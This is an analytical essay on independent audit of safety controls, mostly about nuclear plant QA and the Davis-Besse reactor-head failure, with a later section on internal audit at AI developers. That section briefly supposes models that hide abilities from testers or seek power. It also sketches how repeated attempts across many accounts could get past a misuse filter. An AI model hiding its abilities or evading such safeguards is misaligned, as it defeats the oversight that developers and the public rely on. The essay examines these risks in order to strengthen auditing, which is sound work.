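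The study also found that the regulator, the NRC, had focused its past QA efforts on "form and paper" rather than on how people carried out the programmes and whether the finished work was any good. This probably affected the companies' own auditors too, because when inspectors ask for documents, a company has good reason to build a QA department that is good at producing them.

Altman and colleagues also asked why problems had gone unrecognised for so long. Utilities and the NRC had both failed to see the management weaknesses behind individual defects, and important information had been partly lost as it passed from the working level to top managers. An auditor may find fifty bad welds and report each one properly, but the company learns little if nobody notices that the same poorly trained crew made them all. They recommended better analysis of trends and comprehensive audits by outsiders.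 Their evidence came from construction sites, where crews and contractors change, so their findings may not apply fully to an operating plant with a permanent QA staff.

The 1985 meeting about Millstone 3 covered two kinds of audit that Stone & Webster carried out. Programme audits concentrated on procedures, document control, approvals, and whether documents were complete and clear, while technical audits concentrated on whether the design was consistent and would work. NRC staff told the meeting that past programme audits had not succeeded in detecting problems, although the meeting record gives no figures to support this.

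A technical audit can find errors that a programme audit misses, such as an undersized electrical cable. An engineer can calculate the cable's size by the approved procedure, have a colleague sign the calculation and file it correctly, but if the calculation uses too low a load, the cable will still be too small. A programme auditor sees a complete file. A technical auditor can find the error by checking the inputs or repeating the calculation.

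The main findings of Stone & Webster's technical audits included undersized cables. The auditors also found that drawings for a heat exchanger's foundation left out its lateral supports, and that errors in electrical diagrams would have made motor-operated valves work incorrectly. The firm had to change more than 30 diagrams, as well as hardware in the panel from which operators could shut down the reactor remotely.

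The plant's owner presented these findings to persuade the NRC that Millstone 3 did not need an independent review of its design, so it had a reason to make the technical audits look good. It gave no comparable list of what the programme audits had found. Still, the defects were specific and some were serious, and the firm's figures show how much of its earlier auditing had gone into programme audits.

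| Year | Hours on programme audits | Hours on technical audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2,900 | None |
| 1982 | 2,900 | None |
| 1983 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 1984 | 4,350 | 4,400 |
| 1985 (planned) | 4,300 | 2,900 |

Technical audits took a lot of skilled labour. Stone & Webster used sixteen people with a combined 219 years of nuclear experience to audit the residual heat removal system, which cools the reactor after shutdown. NRC staff pointed out that an independent design review still took about twice as many hours as one of these audits. Stone & Webster replied that its series of audits had a broader scope.

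But such a thorough audit could cover only a small part of the plant. By the time of the meeting, residual heat removal was the only complete system at Millstone 3 that the technical auditors had examined. The plant received its operating licence in 1986 and, Lochbaum reported, then ran for many years with serious flaws in two other systems, auxiliary feedwater and recirculation spray, both of which help to cool the reactor in an accident. Whether or not these flaws were in the original design, an audit of residual heat removal would have been unlikely to find them.

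### What performance-based came to mean

In August 1990, the NRC issued a new section of its review plan with performance-based criteria for QA. Brach (1991), in *Report of ASQC Interface Meeting*, described it as less prescriptive than before, with more emphasis on matching the effort to the importance of the equipment. The NRC did not impose it on existing plants. The agency planned about eight visits in 1991 to see how companies were improving their purchasing, including whether they had begun to use performance-based audits of suppliers.

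A committee of the American Society for Quality Control had surveyed energy companies and found that they interpreted the terms for these activities very differently. Its draft guidelines, which Brach attached to his report, described audits as focused on procedural compliance and overall performance. A separate "technical evaluation" would check whether something would work. This was usually done by one to five people, who might repeat calculations, inspect equipment or use plant tests.

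Separating the two jobs lets each team use the right skills, but a company could then complete its compulsory audits on schedule and cut the technical evaluations when money is short. Including some technical work in the audit programme, as Stone & Webster did, is safer because managers cannot drop it without changing the plan.

The NRC is now considering a larger change, proposed in July 2026, that would let companies choose a new QA framework, in line with international practice, instead of the existing one (NRC, 2026). The new criteria would form an Appendix T, according to *NRC Proposes Changes to Reactor Licensing Regs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Balch & Bingham. They would be performance-based and would let companies put more effort into the equipment that matters most, as Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explained. The NRC would also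 stop overseeing suppliers where it considered this appropriate. Public comments closed on 31 August.

Unlike a performance-based audit, a performance-based regulation sets the result a company must achieve and leaves it more freedom over the method. A company could use that freedom to replace routine document checks with tests of its emergency breakers, or it could just do fewer checks. Doing fewer checks is cheaper in the short run, so the company's choice will depend largely on whether the regulator asks to see test results.

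### What QA needs to find serious defects

A QA department can check every system superficially and still audit some of them well. A department of ten auditors has about 16,000 working hours a year. Two technical audits of the size that Stone & Webster carried out in 1984 would take 4,400 of these, a little over a quarter, leaving the rest for routine work. If the company picks two different systems each year, starting with those whose failure would do the most harm, it can cover ten in five years.

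The routine audits would still be useful, because they can reveal simple neglect such as Cooper's overdue breakers. But auditors need to compare the plant's procedures with the original source, such as the manufacturer's instructions or the design calculations.

The technical audits need people who can recognise a bad design, and few QA departments employ enough of them. Stone & Webster solved this by having its QA staff lead the audits while senior engineers from other departments did most of the technical work. None of the engineers had direct responsibility for the activities they audited. The 1991 draft guidelines were more flexible and allowed the best-qualified people to take part even if they had responsibilities in the area under review, as long as nobody evaluated their own work.

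That flexibility is risky if an engineer has to criticise the work of close colleagues. A company can reduce the risk by borrowing engineers from another plant, or by letting a QA manager who doesn't report to the plant superintendent decide which findings go into the report. The auditors also need the authority to insist on a test when managers would rather keep the plant running.

Borrowed engineers bring up-to-date knowledge of the equipment, but they return to their own departments after a few months. A company that relies on them has to find new people for each audit, and managers are usually least willing to lend their best engineers.

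## The case for a specialised audit unit

A company can employ engineers as full-time auditors in a separate unit instead of borrowing them for audits. Operating managers then can't call them back or decide whether they get promoted. The case for such a unit is that its members work closely enough with a control to understand it, but report to someone who doesn't run it.

Suppose a plant tests an emergency diesel generator every quarter, and the generator must reach full speed within 10 seconds. It takes 8.1 seconds in the first test, 8.7 in the second and 9.3 in the third. A compliance auditor sees three tests on schedule and three passes. A committee that meets twice a year will probably never see the figures. An engineer who specialises in auditing generators will notice that each start takes 0.6 seconds longer than the last, and that at this rate the generator will fail its test in six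 months.

Finding the cause of a problem may mean dismantling a generator, which the plant manager would rather put off until the next planned shutdown. If the manager also appraises the engineer investigating the problem, the engineer has a reason to agree to the delay. A member of a specialised audit unit can take the disagreement to head office at much less personal risk.

The unit can also spend more time on the safeguards it thinks are weakest. It can devote three months to a plant's generators, for example, whereas a QA department has to work through every written requirement. This leaves the unit less time for other safeguards, so it needs a QA department to cover them.

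### Safety engineers after Three Mile Island

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for a new body at nuclear plants, the independent safety engineering group. This was one item in NUREG-0737, the NRC's list of requirements arising from the accident. NRC staff checked for these groups using *Operational Review* (1981), part of their guide to reviewing licence applications.

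A group needed at least five engineers who did no other job, unless the NRC accepted an alternative. They worked at the plant but reported to a senior technical official elsewhere in the company, who had to be outside the management chain for power production. A company with several plants could centralise some of the work and keep a slightly smaller group at each site. Five full-time engineers have about 1,000 working days a year between them, compared with perhaps 50 for a part-time committee.

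The engineers looked for ways to make the plant safer by studying how it ran and reading NRC notices and reports of operating experience. They also watched operations and maintenance to check that people did the work correctly, and audited repairs, modifications and operating problems.

This reading could be as useful as the audits. An engineer assigned to do it would have had good reason to follow up General Electric's neglected warning about the control switches at LaSalle.

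But the groups had less power than their independence might suggest. NRC's *Independent Safety Engineering Group (ISEG)*, an extract from one plant's technical specifications, describes their authority as making detailed recommendations, such as new procedures or changes to equipment. They had to send management a summary of their work at least once a month, but the 1981 guide did not require a way for them to report to the directors. It also required little experience. An engineer needed a bachelor's degree and two to four years in the field, including one or two in nuclear power. Someone in their mid-twenties could qualify, and might find it hard to contradict a maintenance manager with thirty years at the plant.

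The requirement is good evidence of what the NRC thought plants lacked after a serious accident, but it is not evidence that the groups found more defects than QA auditors did. At Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, the engineering group missed serious damage to the reactor.

### Britain's internal regulators

British nuclear companies have given their specialised units more authority. They often call the units' work internal regulation or independent oversight. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator, ordinarily expects a company to have such a unit or another body with similar abilities. This expectation comes from ONR's guidance for inspectors, *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), which does not set legal requirements.

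For ONR, independence means that people who challenge a decision should not manage the activity, have a stake in it or have helped to develop the idea. The American rule that Nuclear Management Company relied on was less strict and required only that reviewers not be directly responsible for the work.

Internal regulators should be able to act wherever they see fit and take a concern to the top of the company. They can advise managers to halt an activity, though the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not say they should be able to order a halt. ONR also suggests they issue letters of safety concern, which managers have to answer formally. Suppose the internal regulators write that the repair of a cooling pump is unsound. The manager can still run the pump but has to record the reasons, and the letter is evidence that the manager was warned.

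Internal regulators have more direct control at hold points, where work stops until certain people agree it can continue. ONR's inspectors look for arrangements that require internal regulators to agree before a company commissions new plant or returns equipment to service. Under such arrangements, a manager who wants to restart a reactor has to persuade them first.

The Safety Directors Forum, a body of senior nuclear executives, published a guide to good practice for these units, *Independent Oversight* (2025). It recommends that a unit's members have authority to go anywhere, speak to anyone and look at anything, including the work of less independent auditors. If the company wants to put an area off limits, whoever approved the unit's mandate must agree. That would normally be the chair, the chief executive or a director, so a plant manager couldn't do it alone.

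Specialised audit units have no standard size. The Safety Directors Forum recommends enough permanent staff to run the basic programme and to judge any work outsiders do for the unit. It wants companies to keep a close watch on scarce specialists, such as experts in preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions, because the unit may lose an ability if one leaves.

ONR expects the unit to report to the most senior director for nuclear safety and to have access to the board through that person. If the safety director softens a finding, the other directors may never hear the original. As a precaution, the Safety Directors Forum wants the unit's staff to be able to go outside their own management, to the chief executive or another member of the board, with a serious concern that they cannot resolve.

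The guidance describes good practice but gives no figures on what these units find. The Safety Directors Forum lists a fall in findings by outside regulators as one sign of a healthy unit, but it also says that a good unit can allow regulators to stand back. If ONR halves its visits because it trusts the unit, it may report half as many findings even if the plant is no safer.

The Forum also sees no point in pushing a company towards excellence if the company only wants to comply with the law. This makes sense when auditors are choosing which improvements to recommend, but a company with low ambitions may be the one that most needs its auditors to aim higher.

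### TEPCO's oversight office

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down in March 2011 after an earthquake and tsunami. Two years later, the company created an internal regulator directly under its board. According to TEPCO's *Establishment of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office* (2013), the purpose was to strengthen the board's control of nuclear safety risks. TEPCO chose John Crofts, a former director at the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, to lead it.

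The office had about 20 members. The organisation chart in TEPCO's *Overview of the Nuclear Safety Oversight Office* shows the office reporting to the board, overseeing the nuclear division and offering it suggestions. This reporting line was stronger than that of the American engineering groups and more direct than the one ONR describes. Crofts had also made his career outside TEPCO, so he was less likely to share its assumptions.

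TEPCO (2015) later named Crofts its executive officer for nuclear safety. A senior title can help an auditor be heard, but executives who help to decide safety policy cannot independently audit the result. TEPCO also gave the office's monitoring results their own section in a progress report, separate from the nuclear division's self-assessment. This is good practice because readers can compare the two.

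TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant later had serious security failures, which shows that a company can have an expert unit under its board and still have serious problems at a plant. The office can be faulted for missing them only if plant security was part of its work and it did not warn the board. The founding announcement emphasises nuclear safety and does not make clear whether the office also covered security. If the office did warn the board, the problem was a failure to act on the warning, and a better auditor would not have helped.

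### Schuett's argument for AI developers

Schuett proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI models should each have an internal audit function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board. This function would be a specialised audit unit in the sense used here if its staff also had the technical knowledge to audit safeguards.

He first argues that auditors could detect gaps in a developer's evaluations, which may not test for every dangerous ability a model has. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and find out which tests other developers run. Laboratory results may also be a poor guide to real use, so auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones to see how far decision-makers should trust them.

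The people who run evaluations often built the model and want to release it. Auditors could sit in on their discussions and challenge convenient interpretations. Most evaluations also record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers might hide an ability. Auditors with the right skills could run experiments to look for such deception.

Auditors could also hire outsiders to try to breach the company's security, and check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed them to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was complying only on paper.

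The board depends heavily on what executives choose to tell it. In Schuett's scheme, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of audit says how far to trust that report. Suppose the risk officer reports that a model is unlikely to help with a serious cyberattack. The head of audit might add that the testers spent only two days trying to get it to help, and the directors would then know not to rely on the estimate.

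Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Board members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett uses the case to show how much can depend on what directors know, but does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome.

Finally, auditors could be a contact point for whistleblowers. For example, an engineer may see early signs that a model is seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it and threatens to fire anyone who objects. The engineer could go to the auditors, who do not work for the research lead and can take the concern to the board. Sensitive technical details would also stay inside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal auditors. It could still make their audits more thorough, because an engineer may report a problem that no one had planned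 to check for.

One of the three limits Schuett concedes is that auditors take up people's time and can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that added weeks or months. He argues that such a delay can be in the company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. That argument is weaker for safety controls, because much of the harm from a failed safeguard may fall on people outside the company.

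Another limit is capture, because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who formally answer to the board. Schuett therefore also wants external auditors and independent testers. Researchers have used experiments to study whether reporting to a board makes auditors more candid. The last limit is the auditors' skill, since few people know both AI and auditing.

Schuett judges that the benefits outweigh these limits, but he had no results from AI companies to test this, because none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He cites studies from other companies that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are encouraging but may not carry over to AI safeguards, because auditors have much less experience with how those fail than with financial controls.

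### Auditing a misuse safeguard

Schuett left open how a developer should set up the function and what its auditors would do day to day. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four choices: what to audit, who does the work, how often, and what information the auditors can see. Its ratings of the options are reasoned judgements, not measurements. A hypothetical audit of a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks shows what the choices involve.

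The company first has to decide what the audit will cover. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model and its built-in safeguards, audits of the systems around it (such as monitoring and incident response), and audits of governance (who makes decisions and on what information). Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss what is happening in the technical systems. Equifax, a credit agency, had written policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach, for example, but left known software flaws unrepaired.

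Suppose specialists try 300 new attacks on the filter and it blocks them all. A filter that missed 1% of such attacks would have only about a 5% chance of blocking all 300, so the true miss rate is probably lower. But even a 1% miss rate is dangerous if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has the same independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

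If the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker's chance of getting past the filter falls to about 5%. If the attacker opens twenty accounts, it rises back to 63%. To judge the safeguard, the auditors therefore have to look beyond the filter and find out whether the company's monitoring would detect that the twenty accounts belong to one person, and whether the executives who approved the release knew the limits of both the filter and the monitoring.

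The next choice is whether to staff the audit in-house or outsource it. In-house staff can work without sharing secrets outside the company, but outsiders give their conclusions less weight. A wholly outsourced team is quick to set up, but it needs access to sensitive material and may have its own conflict of interest if its firm also sells consulting. Gomez and colleagues consider an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists the most flexible option. A company can also change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

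In a sample plan, Gomez and colleagues allow 100 days for an audit of a safety filter. The company in this example also allows 100 days, but its audit covers all three levels.

| Part of the audit | Level | Who does it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devise and run 300 new attacks | Model | Outside specialists | 30 |
| Test whether monitoring links related accounts | System | In-house engineers | 30 |
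| Follow 40 alerts from detection to response | System | In-house auditors | 20 |
| Check who approved the release, and on what evidence | Governance | Head of audit | 10 |
| Plan the audit and write the report | All | Head of audit | 10 |

The company then has to decide how often to repeat the audit. Annual audits are normal for high-risk areas in other industries, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would cover only about one release in three. Auditing the other two in full would take 200 more days, while repeating only the 300 attacks on them would take 60. The company could also automate some checks, such as whether the filter is switched on and whether alerts are reaching the people who respond to them.

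If someone finds a new way round the filter, the company can order a rapid review outside the normal schedule. A rapid review typically takes six to eight weeks, so the next model could be halfway to release before the auditors report. The engineers should therefore start fixing the filter without waiting for the auditors' findings.

The last choice is how much access to give the auditors. They can begin with policies and organisation charts, which are not very sensitive, and then read the procedures for testing the filter. To learn how people respond to alerts in practice, they need interviews and incident records. They also need technical material, such as the filter's design, its test results and logs of real conversations. An attacker could use some of this material, and the logs contain users' private information.

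Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each auditor only the access the job requires. The outside specialists could attack the filter through an ordinary interface, with a limited number of queries and no access to its design. In-house auditors could read the logs in a "clean room", a closed computer system that records their actions and prevents them from copying anything out. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked under similar limits when OpenAI gave it temporary access to two models' hidden reasoning.

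If the company refuses to show its logs, auditors can still assess whether the monitoring is well designed, but not whether it works. Under auditing standards, they would have to state that they can give only limited assurance. Directors should treat that as a finding in itself and ask who refused access.

Suppose the auditors do see the logs and find that, for 11 of the 40 alerts, the company had deleted the conversation before anyone investigated. Gomez and colleagues use a similar finding as an illustration and suggest keeping flagged conversations for longer, such as 90 days. A few months later, the auditors would check whether the conversations from a new set of alerts had been kept.

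A filter that let attacks through needs a different kind of re-audit. If the auditors give the engineers every successful attack, the engineers can train the filter to block those exact requests without fixing the underlying weakness. The auditors should share enough examples to explain the problem and keep some back for the next test.

### Scarce experts and former colleagues

The obvious objection to a specialised unit is that too few people can do this work. Each engineer who audits safeguards leaves one fewer to build them, so a company with ten people who understand its filter may be reluctant to move two of them to auditing.

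The shortage is less severe than it looks, because much of an audit does not need the rarest skills. In the hypothetical audit, only 30 of the 100 days require someone who can devise new attacks, and an outsider does that work. Following alerts through the company or checking who approved a release takes persistence and ordinary audit training. System audits can also use methods that computer security auditors have developed over many years.

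A company still needs some experts of its own. The Safety Directors Forum describes three approaches, which companies can combine: recruiting specialists and teaching them to audit, teaching auditors a specialty, or bringing in outside help. Schuett recommends a mix of the first two for AI developers, and thinks AI could assist the auditors. But if a company uses its own model to audit that model's safeguards, the model may have the same blind spots as the safeguards. A company that brings in outside help also needs someone inside who knows enough to tell a good audit from a superficial one.

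Another problem with experts hired from within the company is that they may have helped build the control they audit. They know its weak points better than anyone, but they may be embarrassed by a defect or too sure that their design works. Gomez and colleagues call for a cooling-off period before such people audit their former work. In Britain, the Safety Directors Forum expects auditors to pass an audit to a colleague if they recently took part in a decision it covers.

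A unit of twenty can easily excuse auditors from reviewing controls they built, but a unit of five will find it hard. If its only electrical engineer has to stand aside, the others may not be able to judge an electrical fault. A practical answer is to treat the person who built the control as a witness. For example, the designer of an AI filter can tell the auditors where it is likely to fail, while someone else chooses the tests and decides what goes into the report.

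Auditors can also become involved in a control after they join the unit. The American engineering groups helped set requirements for plant activities that they then audited. In Britain, an internal regulator who agrees to the restart of a reactor has a stake in the restart proving safe. If the unit has enough members, it can give later audits of that decision to someone who had no part in it.

A cooling-off period covers only an auditor's previous job, but the next job can also affect an audit. An engineer who spends a year in the audit unit and hopes to return to the filter team has a reason to go easy on that team. The company could bar auditors from joining a team they have recently audited, though some good engineers might then refuse to join the unit. It could also make auditing a career that people want to stay in. The Nuclear Institute, for example, now awards a professional qualification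 for British nuclear auditors.

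## One plant where all three arrangements missed the same damage

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio had QA auditors, an offsite review committee and, for some years, a group of independent safety engineers. Each had at least one chance to notice acid collecting on top of the reactor. By March 2002 the acid had eaten through the steel down to a thin inner lining.

The three bodies watched the same equipment for the same owner, so differences between companies cannot explain why they failed in different ways. Most of the evidence comes from *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting* (2002), the NRC's transcript of an August 2002 meeting at which managers from the plant's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), explained to the NRC why nobody had found the damage.

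### The hole in the reactor head

The reactor sits in a steel vessel with a domed lid, called the head. Control rods enter the reactor through tubes called nozzles in the head. The water inside is hot and under high pressure, and it contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. At Davis-Besse a nozzle cracked, water leaked onto the head, and the acid corroded the steel around the nozzle.

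The cavity had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches and went through all 6.63 inches of the steel, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department summary. Only a stainless steel lining, which the NRC describes as 3/8 of an inch thick, was holding back the water, and it was not designed to carry that load. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems.

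The damage came to light during repairs, not through an audit. According to an NRC bulletin, workers were repairing cracked nozzles on 6 March when one tipped over and came to rest against its neighbour. Staff investigated why it had moved and found that the steel around it was gone.

Signs of trouble went back at least six years. The table draws on a timeline in FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), the slides managers showed at the August meeting.

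| Date | Warning sign | What the plant did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Mounds of boric acid on the head | Left the head uncleaned and closed the report after two years and nine months |
| 1998 | Uneven layer of acid over most of the head, with fist-sized lumps | Cleaned only part of the head |
| November 1998 | Air coolers in the reactor building needed their first cleaning since 1992 | Cleaned them repeatedly, but did no root-cause analysis until 2002 |
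| July 1999 | Rust on the filters of a radiation monitor | Blamed a metal-testing product and corrosion in the coolers or nearby pipes |
| 2000 | Large deposits, some of which had flowed like lava through openings at the edge of the head | Restarted the reactor without cleaning the head completely |

Staff had innocent explanations for much of this. Gaskets in the joints above the head were prone to leak, so acid on the head could have come from them rather than from a cracked nozzle. But the explanations became harder to believe. In November 1999 an independent laboratory concluded that the particles on the filters probably came from a steam leak. Staff had once changed the filters monthly but eventually had to change them every day or two.

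FENOC's investigators examined 22 internal reports of such problems. Engineers and operators had underestimated most of them, treated the symptoms, and never considered them together. The investigators also concluded that the plant's programmes for inspecting the equipment and controlling boric acid would have prevented serious damage if staff had followed them. An auditor therefore only needed to check whether staff were cleaning and inspecting the head as the rules required, not to predict a new kind of corrosion.

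### A QA warning that managers ignored

QA came closest to identifying the underlying problem. Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, told the NRC that QA auditors had criticised the plant's corrective action programme, in 1999 as he remembered it. They had reported that root-cause analyses were poor, the same problems kept coming back, and nobody was tracking trends. Senior managers did little about these findings.

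The warning applied directly to the reactor, where the plant was repeatedly cleaning its air coolers without finding out where the dirt came from. If managers had acted on QA's findings in 1999, they would probably have ordered a proper analysis of the coolers long before 2002. That analysis might have led them to the reactor head, although FENOC said it was not clear that the warning signs could have revealed the problem in time. But John Grobe of the NRC said that earlier identification would have prevented damage on this scale, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

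QA's other known contribution was a harmful report in 2000 that workers had cleaned the head thoroughly. Myers said the auditor had obviously never really gone down to the head.

A false assurance like this can be worse than no audit. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the head is still dirty. An auditor who looks at the head judges it correctly 95% of the time, so a report that it is clean should reduce the manager's estimate to 5%. An auditor who only reads a signed work order will report that the head is clean whether it is or not, so the estimate should stay at 50%. The manager can't tell the two reports apart without knowing which kind of audit was done.

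The auditor would have had some difficulty seeing the head, because workers inspected and cleaned it through openings of about five by seven inches around its edge. But a photograph from the 2000 outage shows red deposits that had come from the top of the head. Even without any knowledge of corrosion, an auditor could have asked for another photograph after the cleaning.

The plant also had a recent reason to take boric acid seriously. In 1998 staff found two nuts missing from a leaking valve and declared it inoperable. The company carried out three root-cause analyses of the valve's problems. In October 2000 a review judged the resulting corrections effective, although the plant had restarted that spring with acid still on the reactor head. The corrections may well have worked for the valve, but an auditor checking whether the plant had learned to control boric acid would have needed to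 look at other equipment too.

According to FENOC's slides, there was little evidence that QA was involved in the boric acid problem, and its written findings were of mixed quality. The two findings that Myers described fit that assessment. The auditors had analysed the corrective action programme well, but one of them accepted the plant's account of a piece of equipment.

### A review board that stayed away during outages

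FENOC's offsite review committee, the company nuclear review board, met routinely, but Myers said it typically did not meet at the plant while staff were doing work such as boric acid inspections. They did this work during refuelling outages, when they were too busy to receive the board.

This arrangement was convenient for the plant, but it kept the board away during refuelling outages, the only times it could easily have watched people inspect the head. Davis-Besse refuelled about every two years. It had three outages between 1996 and 2000, and acid was on the head in all of them. Between outages, board members could learn about the head only from documents and presentations.

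The board did hear about one of the warning signs. According to FENOC's timeline, the board was told in July 1999 that the air coolers would soon run longer between cleanings because the level of Magnaflux, a product for finding cracks in metal, was falling. Plant staff were blaming Magnaflux for the rust on the plant's filters.

Board members could have tested this explanation without already knowing whether it was right, because the plant had given them a prediction to check. At the next meeting they could have asked for the dates of the last ten cleanings. If the intervals were not getting longer, the board would have had reason to doubt the explanation and ask for a root-cause analysis. The timeline shows no such challenge. In December 2000 staff were still writing reports about the effect of the cleaning.

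FENOC hired Darrell Eisenhut, an outside reviewer, to assess the board. Myers expected to make some changes as a result, and thought an outage might be a good time to bring in a few board members to see how the plant carried out its programmes. He doubted that many other companies did this. If he was right, the weakness was common outside Davis-Besse.

### Safety engineers who had doubts but agreed

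By 2002 the plant no longer had an independent safety engineering group. The managers at the meeting were vague about its history. Steve Loehlein, who led the investigation, associated it with 1987. Mario DeStefano, a QA supervisor on his team, described reviews by the group in the mid and late 1990s and another shortly before the 2000 outage.

In that last review, the group considered a proposal to delay modifying the service structure, the housing above the head. Workers inspected and cleaned the head through openings at the bottom of this housing. The plant wanted to wait until its fourteenth refuelling outage, which at the usual interval would have been in about 2004.

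DeStefano said that the engineers seemed uneasy. They asked whether the plant was sure it could not do the work in the twelfth outage, in 2000, or the thirteenth, in 2002. They eventually agreed that the work did not have to be done immediately. Grobe said that even this group had a production focus. DeStefano agreed about the case he had seen, but added that the group did not appear often in the documents.

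The engineers had a technical doubt, but they raised it as a question and accepted the plant's answer. They could have agreed to the delay on the condition that workers removed all the acid in 2000 and someone from the group checked the result. That would have kept the plant on schedule and let the group find out whether the delay was safe.

The group's lack of power may have influenced its members. Groups of this kind could only make recommendations, and engineers who expect to be overruled have less reason to object. British internal regulators who control a hold point would have been in a stronger position, since managers would have needed their agreement to proceed. But one review is too little evidence to show whether the group gave in to pressure or honestly misjudged the risk. DeStefano also said that the group had made more of a difference in earlier years.

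### Where the audits broke down

The four steps of a thorough audit separate these failures more clearly than a general complaint about weak oversight.

| Check | Coverage | Detection | Candid reporting | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA's criticism of corrective actions, 1999 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Managers did little |
| QA's report on the head, 2000 | On paper only | No | Auditor reported a clean head | No finding to act on |
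| Review board | Heard about the coolers, but was away during inspections | No | No known warning | No finding to act on |
| Safety engineers' review of the delay | Yes | Doubts only | Asked questions, then agreed | Engineers accepted the delay |

A better reporting line would have helped most with the 1999 criticism, because the auditors had already raised the issue and needed someone to make the managers respond. It would not have helped with the 2000 report, because auditors who hadn't looked at the head would have given the directors the same wrong answer. The review board needed to visit at different times, and the engineers needed to insist on evidence.

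All three bodies took important information from the plant without testing it, and to that extent they were not independent checks. QA accepted that the head was clean, the board heard that the coolers would improve, and the engineers accepted that the modification could wait.

People outside the company shared some of the plant's assumptions. GAO, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found in 2004 that the NRC had known that nozzles could crack and heads could corrode at plants like Davis-Besse. The NRC did not consider this an immediate concern, so it did not change its inspections to look for the damage. It also let the plant delay a shutdown, relying partly on a flawed estimate that understated the risk but still put it above the level the agency generally accepted.

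The plant's staff had known that nozzles would crack eventually, but they expected older plants to have the problem first. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC later accused them of believing that it "can't happen". An NRC task force found that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review experience at other plants adequately, and it made 51 recommendations. The NRC's inspectors did not depend on FENOC for their pay or careers, so independence alone would not have been enough to find the cavity.

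### How far to trust the managers' account

FENOC's managers wanted permission to restart the plant, and several were new to their jobs, so it suited them to describe a failure by their predecessors that new leadership could fix. Three members of the investigating team worked at Davis-Besse. Others came from FENOC's two other plants, Perry and Beaver Valley, or from a consulting firm.

On the other hand, the team interviewed more than 120 people and examined about 700 documents, and some of its conclusions embarrassed the company's leaders. For example, it found that FENOC's bonus scheme rewarded senior staff more for production than for safety. It also reported that QA had warned managers and that they had done little, which managers would be unlikely to admit if they wanted to put all the blame on the auditors.

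The plant's records are less reliable than they might seem. NRC investigators later concluded that FENOC, the company, had wilfully failed to remove the acid on several occasions and wilfully failed to give the regulator complete and accurate information, according to NRC's *EA-05-071*. In April 2005 the NRC proposed penalties of $5.45 million. In its *Reply to a Notice of Violation*, FENOC accepted full responsibility for failing to carry out its boric acid and corrective action programmes properly. If some of the plant's records were false, auditors who relied on them were misled as well as careless.

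There was a later dispute about how early anyone could have detected the leak. After an insurance claim over the damage, FENOC had to reassure the NRC that it stood by its original explanation. It said it had not meant to suggest that the leak would have been impossible to identify before the 2000 outage even if staff had cleaned the head. If the leak was detectable only from 2000, the review board's silence in 1999 is easier to excuse, but QA's report of a clean head in 2000 is not.

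Even an honest account of one plant could not show how often each arrangement fails. If twenty plants had the same three bodies, and all three missed serious damage at just one plant, anyone who studied only that plant would see three failures out of three. The account also leaves out any defects the auditors had caught earlier, as Lochbaum's count may have done. The case therefore shows that having all three bodies does not make a company safe, but it is no basis for ranking them.

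### What changed, and whether it worked

FENOC created a vice president of oversight who reported to the company's president and directly to its board. This was a clear improvement, but an executive who also answers to the president is not fully independent of management.

FENOC's *Davis-Besse Management and Human Performance Improvement Plan* (2002) set out further changes in September. The company based part of the plan on a separate root-cause analysis it had commissioned of its QA department's effectiveness. Loehlein, who led the main investigation, was by then the manager of quality assessment. The department was to audit corrective actions in detail, and the company also promised to improve the review board.

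A new engineering assessment board would check the quality of engineers' work. Myers said a similar board had worked well at FENOC's other plants, where he considered it better than the old safety engineering group. It may have been better at catching mistakes in engineering documents. But the plant's staff hadn't followed written rules that would have protected the head, so somebody still had to go and look at the equipment.

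Some of the company's measures of success were also weak. It planned to count the problem reports that QA wrote and how many of them described repeated problems. The count of repeats was useful because QA had complained about repeated problems in 1999, but an auditor can increase the total number of reports by reporting trivial faults.

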